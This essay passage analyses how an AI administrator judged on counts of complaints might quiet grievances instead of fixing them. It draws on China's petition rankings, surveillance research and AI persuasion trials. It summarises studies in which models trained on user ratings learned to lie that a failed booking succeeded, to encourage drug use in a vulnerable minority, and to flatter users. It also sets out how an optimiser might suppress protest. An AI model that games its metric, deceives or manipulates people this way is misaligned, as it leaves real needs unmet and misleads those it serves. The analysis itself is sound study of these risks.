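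## Whether an administrator judged on discontent would fix grievances or quiet them

Suppose Lowmere's council adds a term for public contentment to the formula, and the administrator measures it by counting complaints. In one district, 1,000 households complain that their homes are unsafe. The administrator has three ways to lower the count.

| Measure | Cost | Complaints removed | Removed per unit spent | Homes made safe |
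|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the homes | 100 | 600 | 6 | 600 |
| Pay the organisers of the complaints to stop | 10 | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| Make the complaint form longer | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Per unit spent, the longer form does 33 times as much for the score as the repairs, and the residents need the repairs.

Even a city rich enough to do all three might skip the repairs, because quieting people first makes repairs look like worse value. Suppose each measure removes its percentage of the remaining complaints. The form cuts 1,000 complaints to 800, and the payments cut those to 560. Repairs would then remove only 336 complaints, though they would still cost 100 and make 600 homes safe. If each complaint removed is worth 0.2 in the formula, the value of the repairs has fallen from 120 to 67, which is less than their cost, so the administrator leaves the homes as they are.

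This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The usual paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Complaints were a fair guide to the state of the housing as long as they fell mainly because homes improved. Once the council scores the administrator on complaints, it will look for any way to reduce them, and most of those ways cost less than fixing a roof. Without any ill will, it could try 20 versions of the complaint form and keep whichever one produced the fewest complaints.

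There are at least six ways to lower measured discontent:

- Redress removes the cause, as when the city repairs the homes.
- Compensation leaves the cause in place and pays people for putting up with it, for example by cutting their rent.
- Deterrence makes complaining risky. Tenants who complain might lose their place on a waiting list.
- Obstruction makes complaining harder, as the longer form does.
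- Distraction gives people something else to think about, such as a street festival on the day of the housing hearing.
- Changing what people want could mean persuading tenants that bad wiring is normal in an old building.

Deterrence, obstruction and distraction are pacification, because they stop people from expressing a grievance without fixing its cause. Persuading tenants to accept bad wiring is also pacification. Compensation is harder to classify. A tenant who would rather have lower rent than a repair has made a fair bargain, but paying off the organisers leaves the other tenants with nothing.

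### China's petition rankings

China has tried judging its officials on a measure of discontent. People with a grievance against local officials can take a petition to Beijing, and from 2003 a wave of them did. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) describes what followed, using interviews with petitioners, police and officials. In late 2004 a central committee began ranking the provinces each month by how many of their people were caught in "non-normal" petitioning, such as kneeling in Tiananmen Square or pretending to storm a government gate. Provinces then ranked their prefectures, and the pressure reached the counties. An official could lose a promotion because of a poor ranking.

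Some local officials settled cases, often by threatening petitioners and then offering them a little money to stop petitioning for good. Many more tried to keep petitioners away from Beijing. They watched people's homes, checked passengers at railway stations and held those they caught in unofficial "black jails". The men sent to bring petitioners back sometimes paid colleagues from other provinces to beat the petitioners, so that the victims would not recognise their attackers. Officials also used a method missing from the list above, bribing staff at the national petition bureau to delete petitions from the computer and police not to register the people they detained. Beijing police officers put the price at 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per person.

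Fixing a grievance could even look dangerous to an official who wanted fewer petitions. A man in Jilin province asked his city to refund 20,000 yuan of retirement insurance that his mother had been misled into buying. The city admitted the request was not unreasonable, but refused because tens of thousands of other retired workers might ask for the same. An AI administrator that forecast complaints accurately would predict the same risk.

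Police and long-time petitioners estimated that the number of petitioners living in Beijing fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2008. The ranking contributed to this, as did the city's demolition of the petitioners' main settlement in 2007. Li, Liu and O'Brien attribute the fall much more to repression and sabotage of the system than to any settling of grievances.

In November 2013, Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* reported that China planned to scrap the ranking. According to Star-Advertiser's *China seeks to reform its petitioning system*, a petition bureau official later confirmed the change at a news conference, and the government hoped it would discourage local officials from obstructing petitioners. The incentive to obstruct petitioners seems to have remained, since a later report, South China Morning Post's *Fewer Chinese citizens filing petitions against authorities*, notes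 that those who reach Beijing can still badly damage local officials' appraisals. Beijing's complaint hotline at least asks callers whether their problem was solved, whereas the ranking only counted petitioners.

### Welfare for people who might cause trouble

Paying people is a gentler way to keep them quiet. China's Dibao, or Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, pays cash to households whose income falls below a local line. The political scientist Jennifer Pan has argued that officials also use it to prevent unrest.

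The best-known evidence is an experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu (*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, 2016), who posted a request for help on the official web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. The supposed writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs while supporting his sick mother and a son at school, and that the local residents' committee had told him he was not eligible for Dibao income support. Counties replied to 32% of these requests. In some versions, assigned at random, he added that people around him were in a similar situation and that they would work out what they could do together. This raised the reply rate by about 10 percentage points. A threat to report the problem to higher officials raised it by 8 points, and a claim to be a loyal, long-standing Communist Party member raised it by 4, which could have been chance.

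A hint of protest drew more replies from officials, but the experiment doesn't show that it gets money, because the researchers counted replies and the family was invented. The added sentences also told officials that other families were going without help, so some of the extra replies may have been a response to greater need rather than fear of a protest.

*Buying Inertia* (Pan, 2015) gives evidence on who receives the money by comparing two families in Qingdao. Mrs Wang, a street vendor whose husband had been injured, asked her residents' committee about Dibao and was told not to apply. In a neighbourhood with similar incomes ten minutes' walk away, the committee had gone out of its way to enrol Mr Li, a healthy, unemployed man in his 40s. Pan attributes the difference to some neighbourhoods directing aid to people who might disturb public order. *Welfare for Autocrats* (Pan, 2020) develops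 the argument. According to Vortherms's (2022) review of the book, officials keep track of "targeted populations", people whom the state sees as potential troublemakers, and these people are more likely to get Dibao than others who are just as poor. The aid brings officials into regular contact with them, which makes them easier to watch.

It is unclear whether this aid prevents much unrest. According to the abstract of Pan's chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance*, it may not reduce protest and similar activity on average among the people it targets, though it can deter particular acts when officials monitor someone closely. *Buying time*, another review of the book, reports that areas which used Dibao for security had more protests about welfare, and their residents thought less of local government. Neighbourhoods post lists of the households that receive Dibao, so people who are refused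 can see who got it instead.

These findings call for caution. Vortherms admires Pan's data but asks under what conditions security aims spread into other programmes, since without an answer a reader could imagine them everywhere. The comparisons between neighbourhoods are also weaker evidence than the web-forum experiment, because nobody assigned the aid at random. Committees may watch residents closely in places that were already restless, which would hide any calming effect. Some of the aid goes to former prisoners, so it could simply be an attempt to stop them reoffending. *Buying time* quotes Pan's reply that this reading accepts the regime's idea of crime, which includes dissent and religious practice. The objection to the label is fair, but it doesn't settle how much of the money is meant for burglars and how much for dissidents.

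### Systems that change what people want

Chinese officials mostly worked on what people did. An AI administrator that talked to residents every day could also work on what they wanted.

Most methods of training AI systems treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person scores the system's actions differently depending on their state of mind, and those actions can change that state.

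In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one the system shows him scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that maximises the total, with each round scored by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple case with two states of mind, where the change from one to the other cannot be reversed. If the changed person could be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. In Lowmere, an administrator scored on contentment could lift the curfew or teach the hostel residents not to mind it, and it would choose whichever was easier.

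An obvious response is to pick a better rule for whether the earlier or the later person's judgment counts, and Carroll and colleagues tried eight such rules.

| The system serves the preferences that people… | Main problem |
|---|---|
| hold at each moment | It can pay to convert them, as with Bob |
| hold at the end | It can pay to produce people who will approve of whatever was done |
| held at the start | They cannot change their minds |
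| would have held without the system | It cannot help them improve on those views, and some harmful influence still pays |
| hold at each moment, with all influence forbidden | It may be unable to do anything useful |
| hold now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| ought to hold | Somebody has to decide what those are |
| might ever hold, acting only if all of them prefer it to inaction | It may again do nothing |

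A rule of serving people's initial preferences would have bound an administrator built in 1780 to British opinion of the slave trade in that year. The last rule is the most appealing for a government because it permits influence that people would welcome both before and after it changed them. But it requires a clear definition of doing nothing, and a government that runs the schools influences people whatever it does.

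### Models trained on approval

Researchers have trained chatbots to please people, with results that resemble the longer complaint form. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user was sure about going to New York in such weather. These replies prevented complaints without getting the user a ticket.

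In a therapy scenario, most users gave sensible ratings, but a small minority rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their habits, while behaving well with everyone else. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

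The pattern changes when a model cannot tell who wants flattery. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the share of simulated users in training who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For every 10-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers, the share of at-fault posters whom the model cleared of blame rose by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty did not measurably help, and standard tests for flattery did not detect the change. When the users' wishes were visible during training, the model mostly flattered those who wanted it. An administrator with a file on every tenant would be closer to that case, and might learn to soothe the tenants who could be soothed and arrange repairs for the others.

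Both studies trained fairly small models on simulated users, but real users seem to reward flattery too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to AI models about their personal conflicts. They rated flattering models as better and more trustworthy, even though those models left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person.

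### How far AI can talk people round

Direct persuasion has been tested in much larger trials. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The leading models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, and in one of the experiments 36–42% of the effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which is a reason to doubt that an administrator rewarded for calming people would do it truthfully.

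AI is also more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare. AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of humans. The advantage came from the amount of information AI could deliver, and it vanished when the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length.

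An administrator scored on complaints would need to change only whether people complained, not their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two studies. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. But the conversations encouraged people to sign, and worked mainly on those who already agreed. The study did not test talking people out of signing, which could be harder.

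People in these experiments were paid to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot, and for eight weeks some people's version covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points. In the covert group, 40% of people never saw the policy mentioned, because nothing in their conversations led to it.

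This is much more reassuring about the chatbots people use for recipes and homework than about a complaints desk. A tenant who reports dangerous wiring has already raised the subject and has to stay until the report is finished. If Lowmere replaced its long form with a chatbot, every complaint would begin with the kind of focused conversation in which persuasion works. The effect might be smaller than in the experiments, because tenants can see the wiring for themselves and care more about it than most people care about basic income.

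### When calming people does them good

Someone could defend the administrator by saying that distress is bad in itself, so relieving it is a benefit. If tenants are terrified by a false rumour that their building is about to collapse, they need an engineer's report and someone patient to explain it. When a loss cannot be undone, a government can offer little besides kindness. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Talking London's anti-Catholic crowd into going home in June 1780 would have saved hundreds of lives. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that people use AI tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to be influenced.

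All of this is right, and a government that never reassured anyone would be cruel. But reassurance raises a contentment score by the same amount whether or not it is true. A tenant who is told that the wiring is safe feels the same relief even if the wiring is about to start a fire.

It is harder to say what is wrong when a person really does stop minding. A hostel resident under a curfew might come to prefer staying in at night after a year of friendly conversations, and would then report no grievance in a survey. The change still seems objectionable if the resident would have refused those conversations at the start had they known the purpose. It also leaves the curfew in place for the next resident.

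### Auditing the cause

The simplest way to tell whether grievances have been fixed or only quieted is to inspect the homes rather than count the complaints. If the district has 5,000 homes, and the 1,000 that produced complaints are the unsafe ones, an inspector who visits 200 homes at random should find about 40 unsafe. After the repairs, the inspector should find about 16. After the longer form and the payments to organisers, the inspector should still find about 40, even though complaints had fallen from 1,000 to 560. Repairs leave the ratio of complaints to unsafe homes at 1, but the form and the payments cut it to 0.56, a warning that people are complaining less for some reason other than safer homes.

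The inspectors should not answer to the administrator or the district, because Chinese officials could get a petition deleted cheaply. They should also visit homes whose tenants never complained, and vary what they check, because the administrator would otherwise learn to satisfy the audit instead of fixing grievances.

Experiments could detect the subtler methods. The council could give a random tenth of tenants the old, short form. If they complained more than neighbours in similar homes, the new form would be obstructing people. The council could also let a random group deal with a human official instead of the chatbot, and compare their opinions with other tenants' a year later. The opinions of those who dealt with the official would be a rough estimate of what people would have thought without the system's influence, which is the baseline Carroll and colleagues use.

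Another test is to tell people what the administrator is doing. Tenants who knew the city's reasons might still accept a rent cut or a counsellor, but few would accept a form designed to make them give up. A method that stops working once people know about it is probably pacification, though some honest methods might also fail, since people often resent being managed.

These checks work best for dissent about means, because nearly everyone agrees on what an unsafe home is. An auditor could easily establish that Lowmere's curfew was still in force after the marches stopped, and an experiment might show that the chatbot had talked the hostel residents out of marching. But the administrator's formula does not treat the curfew as a defect, so someone else would have to decide that it was wrong before an auditor could report it as unrepaired.

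## What AI surveillance does to protest

Deterring protesters used to take a lot of police officers to watch the crowd, recognise faces and find out where people lived. Facial recognition software does much of this work by comparing faces on camera with a database of photographs. It can discourage protest even without arrests, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay at home.

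### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether this happens in China. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands for aid or policy change, and threats to boycott. They matched these with almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition firms. One city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the province's entire population.

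When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 episodes in a quarter, security agencies' purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

A booming city might have both more unrest and more money for software, so the researchers used the weather, much as Wasow used rainfall. From 18 measurements such as thunder and visibility, a program picked the combinations that best predicted unrest, mostly on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest that the weather explained led to even larger purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

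To find out whether the software reduced later unrest, the researchers tested whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where the police already had the software. Comparing places that had bought a lot with places that had bought little would have been misleading, because restless places buy more. In a prefecture with an average stock of the software, one standard deviation more of favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. Having more of both software and cameras cut the effect by more than half, while having more cameras alone did not measurably reduce it.

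Unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random, so something else about the places that bought it could explain the result. The researchers checked some of the possibilities and found that facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no significant difference, and neither did past unrest. This makes it less likely that the police software was just a sign of a richer or better-run local government. But the estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, and it is statistically significant by the usual standard in only two of the four versions of the test. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not consider AI the main source of China's political stability, at least so far.

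The study counted episodes of unrest, not grievances. But the software reduced public demands as well as protests, and surveillance cannot resolve a complaint such as lost wages, so it seems to have quieted people more than it addressed their grievances. Similarly, a 2021 study by the political scientist Xu Xu found that Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its opponents can arrest them and spend less on everyone else, instead of having to keep the whole population fairly content. A later paper by the *AI-tocracy* team, from 2023, found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest at home.

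### Whom punishment silences

Surveillance discourages some people more than others. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model of who falls silent. Each person would like to express some amount of dissent, d, between 0 and 1, and chooses how much to express, a. The government ignores dissent up to a level it tolerates. It notices an act with probability

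v + (1 − v) × a

where v is the strength of its surveillance, so it is more likely to notice stronger dissent. A person's payoff is

b × (1 − d + a) − punishment

where b is boldness, meaning how much the person minds holding back compared with how much they mind punishment.

The table shows how much dissent people with a boldness of 2 would express under a government that tolerates dissent up to 0.2 and has surveillance of 0.5. Under uniform punishment, everyone the government catches above 0.2 loses 1. Under proportional punishment, they lose 2.5 times the amount by which they exceed 0.2.

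| What a person wants to do | Uniform punishment | Proportional punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Complain online (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Join a march (0.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Go on strike (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Block a road (0.8) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under uniform punishment, the marcher cuts back to what the government tolerates, because doing so means giving up only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to avoid an expected punishment of 0.65. The person who wants to block a road goes ahead, because cutting back would mean giving up 1.2 to avoid an expected punishment of 0.9. Under proportional punishment, the marcher still marches, but the road-blocker settles for half of what they wanted to do.

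A government that punishes everyone who protests equally loses information. In Lohmann's model of protest, a leader learns only from moderates, the people whom uniform punishment keeps at home.

Better surveillance makes proportional punishment, which sounds fairer than uniform punishment, much more effective at silencing people. If the government noticed every act, nobody in the table would go above 0.2, because small acts would no longer have a good chance of escaping notice. With the same surveillance but uniform punishment, the road-blocker would still go ahead.

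The government in the model wants only to minimize dissent and punishment. It can always achieve both by tolerating no dissent, seeing everything, and threatening a penalty so harsh that nobody risks it. Since nobody dissents, the government never has to punish anyone, and its record would look excellent.

A government that starts out moderate may take a long time to find that policy. In simulations with 100,000 people, the government changed one setting at random each round and kept the change if its costs fell. In one run it began by tolerating more, because punishing most of the population would have cost too much. Once it tolerated everything, it gradually tightened the rules, and people dissented a little less each time. By round 5,000 it had suppressed nearly all dissent. A round stands for days or weeks, so this would take between 14 years and a century. Daymude and colleagues compare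 this to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, when the Chinese government invited criticism and then sent thousands of critics to labour camps and exile.

How long suppression takes depends mainly on how bold people are. If most people go on dissenting despite the first punishments, each increase in harshness leaves the government worse off, so it reverses it. Doubling average boldness more than doubles the time that dissent can last. Where people are bold enough and want a moderate amount of dissent, the government almost never learns to suppress them and ends up tolerating nearly everything.

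This protection exists only because punishing people costs the government something. Arrests and trials are expensive, but an automatic fine costs almost nothing, so an AI administrator might go on punishing a bold population after a human government would have given up. But the main model leaves out the encouragement that protesters give one another, which could make suppression look easier than it is. In preliminary tests, adding social influence did not by itself let a small, bold minority set off a wider revolt.

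### India, France and the United States in 2026

Democracies use these tools on protesters too. On 20 July 2026, a group called the Cockroach Janta Party led a protest at Jantar Mantar in Delhi over a leaked medical entrance exam, according to The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026). The police later told India's Supreme Court in an affidavit that within a week their software had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each, Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. The police said the system ignores petty offences and keeps no profiles of peaceful protesters without criminal records.

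That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the software had to scan other faces in the crowd to find those people, and its database includes people whom the police have accused but no court has convicted. A database like that could have flagged Martin Luther King. Alabama charged him with felony perjury over his taxes in 1960, and an all-white jury acquitted him.

A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, has asked India's Supreme Court to ban indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law to authorise and regulate it. The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026) describes the petition. It says that the police carried out no privacy assessment and had earlier described the technology as a way to trace missing people and identify the dead. On 13 August the court agreed to hear the case with older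 petitions on the subject.

School students in Créteil, France, began protesting on 21 September about teacher shortages, run-down buildings and Parcoursup, the government software that allocates places in higher education. The yellow vests, a protest movement that began in 2018, joined them on 17 October, and the interior ministry counted 550,000 people on 110 marches. In the opinion article *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*, Mushro (2026) adds that the government has put spyware on organisers' phones and used cameras that scan crowds for signs of violence.

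The ministry also kept some activists away from marches. A 2017 law lets it confine suspected terrorists to their area without a judge's approval. This autumn it used the law on environmental, anti-fascist and pro-Palestinian activists, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Le gouvernement utilise la répression antiterroriste contre la contestation sociale* (2026). La Quadrature campaigns against surveillance, but it cites reports in Mediapart and in Libération, which counted dozens of cases. Officials have also banned people from entering protest areas. Those affected can ask an administrative court to suspend an order, but only after the government has issued it.

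The justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, has announced that facial recognition will be used to identify people who took part in the protests, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026). La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) interviews a reporter from the news site Disclose, who found that all French police and gendarmes already have a facial recognition tool on their work phones and says they use it illegally. The cases in the interview are ordinary identity checks. In one, an 18-year-old in Marseille said officers photographed him and then did not need to see his papers.

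More than 80 American communities have cancelled, rejected or switched off automatic licence-plate readers, according to *La lutte contre les caméras de surveillance est un combat* (Vogel, 2026), which supports the campaign against them. These cameras record passing cars, and police can search the records for protesters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Residents got rid of the cameras by persuading elected officials to drop them, which nobody in Lowmere could do.

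Most people would support some uses of the same technology. Facial recognition helped the FBI identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, and police who can pick out the few people throwing bottles have less reason to arrest a whole crowd. But these examples justify identifying people who have already committed an offence, and the French orders applied to people who had not yet reached the march.

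### Police and soldiers who refuse orders

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out repression. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this has kept governments somewhat in check. A government cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits its police and soldiers from, because its own forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse orders. If AI systems do the surveillance and machines do the fighting, the government has less to fear from disloyal forces or officers who refuse orders.

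Soldiers who refuse orders have sometimes brought down a government. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers mutinied the morning after they fired on a crowd, and the tsar abdicated within a week. But refusal often fails. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, other officers led his troops, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Most soldiers obey most orders, and a refusal tends to matter only when many people join it.

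Human discretion has hurt protesters too. In May 1961 the Birmingham police agreed to stay away for about 15 minutes while the Ku Klux Klan beat the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on interstate buses.

Automation therefore removes a safeguard that was never reliable, and the loss would matter most under a government that many of its own officers thought was wrong. Beraja and colleagues found a small sign of this change in China, where police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. An officer at a desk can still refuse to act on a match, but is less likely to see a neighbour in the crowd and reconsider. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse certain orders, such as firing on a peaceful march, but a government that disliked this could look for another supplier.

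### Stopping people on the way

Violence against peaceful marchers can win them sympathy, as Wasow's work on newspaper coverage suggests, but only if people see it. A government that confines activists to another town on the day of a march prevents a confrontation that reporters could film. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put pressure on the government.

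Moscow's police appear to have already used facial recognition against protesters. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. The police apparently used facial recognition to identify him from pictures online and to find him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Reuters reported the same year that the police were also using the metro's cameras to detain people before a protest took place.

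In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a health app to stop protesters without police having to physically restrain them. Customers of several rural banks had lost access to their savings, and some were travelling to the city to protest. During the pandemic people needed a green code on the app to board a train or enter a building. The officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, as if they might have Covid.

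The depositors worked out what had happened because healthy people had received red codes just when they wanted to protest. The story caused national outrage, the city punished five officials, and hundreds of depositors protested there the next month anyway. Stopping people in advance can cause a scandal if they can find out why they couldn't travel and tell a journalist. An AI administrator that ran the railways could have hidden the reason by telling each depositor that the train was full.

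A scandal about surveillance may also distract from what the protesters wanted. Television viewers who saw police dogs attack children in Birmingham could hardly avoid asking why the children were marching. The Indian petition, by contrast, is about biometric data, and the Supreme Court can decide it without considering the leaked exam.

### Objectives that would lead to the same measures

Human officials chose every measure described so far, and the software did what they wanted. Someone could reasonably blame these rulers and expect a better human government to leave protesters alone, and the American communities that dropped their cameras support this view. An AI administrator, however, could take the same measures without disliking protesters if protest made its objective harder to achieve.

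Under Lowmere's formula, for example, the curfew adds 0.5 to the yearly score, and each march subtracts 0.15 by lowering the safety index. Four marches a year would subtract 0.6, so the administrator would score higher by lifting the curfew. Suppose it can buy facial recognition software that discourages one march in four but lowers income by 0.1 points, which takes 0.04 off the score. The software and the three remaining marches together subtract 0.49, slightly less than the curfew adds. The administrator therefore buys the software and keeps the curfew, even though most of the marches still take place.

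Objectives that sound kinder, or at least neutral, can have similar results.

| The administrator tries to… | It could score well by… |
|---|---|
| minimise injuries at protests | keeping likely marchers at home |
| minimise arrests | banning people from the area before they can commit an offence |
| minimise both dissent and punishment | threatening a penalty so harsh that nobody risks it |
| maximise obedience to the law | allowing lawful marches and preventing every sit-in |

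An administrator that minimised injuries would have kept the dogs away from the children protesting in Birmingham, which is much better than what the city did. But it would also have had a reason to prevent them from protesting by keeping them in school.

Even an administrator that was unsure of its goal and wanted to learn from protest might put up cameras to tell new protesters from regulars. But the cameras would keep some people at home, so it might learn more by counting protesters without identifying anyone.

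An administrator would have no reason to interfere with protests that did not lower its score. But few governments would leave safety, traffic and income out of the formula, and a large march can affect all three. The council could instead forbid the administrator to identify people at lawful assemblies, or to stop them from travelling there, whatever the effect on the score. Such a rule would have prevented the scanning in Delhi and the French orders. It might not prevent measures its drafters had not foreseen, such as cancelling the last bus home.

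## Whether a machine could tell justified disobedience from ordinary lawbreaking

An administrator that leaves people able to break a rule must decide how to treat those who do. It would learn nothing from a protest march that broke curfew if it treated the march like a burglary. But if it excused everyone who claimed to act on principle, ordinary lawbreakers would soon make the same claim. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish these cases in digital environments that people share with software agents, where the institution enforcing the rules may itself be an AI system.

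### Four kinds of deliberate violation

A driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time commits a direct violation. If it speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency, the speeding is a justified exception. A rich owner whose car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter to him, is trolling. Activists commit civil disobedience when they post pictures of breastfeeding and breast self-examination on a platform that bans images of female nipples, hoping to change the ban.

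| Type | Publicity | Reasons | Attitude to the penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | Hides the act | No justification | Wants to avoid it | Punish, and check whether monitoring should improve |
| Justified exception | Doesn't mind either way | A justification | Expects a waiver | Record the breach, and waive or reduce the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Announces the act | An explanation of why the rule should change | Accepts it | Punish, and log a reason for reform |
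| Trolling | Announces the act | None | Wants it | Punish, and keep the case out of the reform log |

The system opens a record for every event it observes, works out which rules applied, and checks whether the person broke any of them. If the person's reasons are missing, it looks for them. It then tests any justification against the evidence. If the evidence supports the justification and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the case is an exception.

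The system puts the remaining breaches through a fixed series of tests. A valid excuse, such as not knowing about the rule, makes a breach unintentional. For a breach to count as civil disobedience, the person must have announced it, given an explanation that fits the evidence, presented it as an attempt to change the rule, and shown a willingness to accept the penalty. For it to count as trolling, the person must have announced it, offered no reasons, and shown signs such as boasting and wanting to be punished. Any other breach counts as a direct violation. The system then applies the response that matches each classification and records any later change of classification.

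An automated tax office built this way could have distinguished Thoreau from a neighbour who forgot to pay, at least once Thoreau explained himself. Punishing civil disobedience removes a burglar's incentive to pose as a protester, but it also deters some of the people whose reasons the log is supposed to collect.

The design by Slavkovik and colleagues is conceptual, and they report no tests of it. They argue that a toy version would have taught them less about the design's weaknesses than analysis did. They also acknowledge that they implicitly assume the institution is infallible, and they leave a way for people to contest its decisions to future work.

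### Protesters who would fail the tests

In 1851, someone hiding a fugitive family in a barn could not announce it without risking the family's return to slavery. The system would therefore class the helper with the taxi that speeds when nobody is looking. It responds to direct violations by reviewing its monitoring, so a growing network of helpers could lead it to search more barns. The helper could claim a justified exception, but the enforcement policy determines which justifications qualify for a waiver, and the government that passed the Fugitive Slave Act would hardly have accepted this one.

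A companion paper, *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), describes a channel for reporting an organisation's wrongdoing. The system replaces the whistleblower's name with a pseudonym, locks the real name in a vault that only designated investigators can open, and logs each time they open it. The channel would not cover someone hiding a family. Even if the government extended it, the helper would have to trust their name to the same government that was hunting the family. It would be safer to let people explain anonymously why they were breaking a rule, without saying when or where, although nobody could then check that they had broken it.

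Susan B. Anthony would fail for another reason, her refusal to pay her fine. Although she voted openly and explained why, a system that took the refusal as unwillingness to accept the penalty would class her vote as a direct violation. Anti-war protesters who block a government building would also fail, because they are not trying to change the law on trespass. The designers could drop these two requirements, but more ordinary lawbreakers would then pass.

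Any such system also depends on what its builders mean by protest. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares the definitions researchers use to label events. One includes strikes and riots, while another covers a crowd expressing disapproval of a person, organisation or recent event. Both require a group to gather in public, so neither would include Thoreau's solitary refusal to pay his poll tax.

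A sincere movement for a bad cause would pass every test. Suppose some Lowmere residents want a stricter curfew. They openly block the door of a migrant hostel, publish their reasons, and go quietly to jail. The system would log a reason for reform, just as it would for the hostel residents who break the curfew, because it checks only that an explanation is relevant, consistent with the person's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. This is defensible for a log, which only records that someone objects. But people would still have to judge whether the civil disobedience it identifies is justified.

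### When genuine cases are rare

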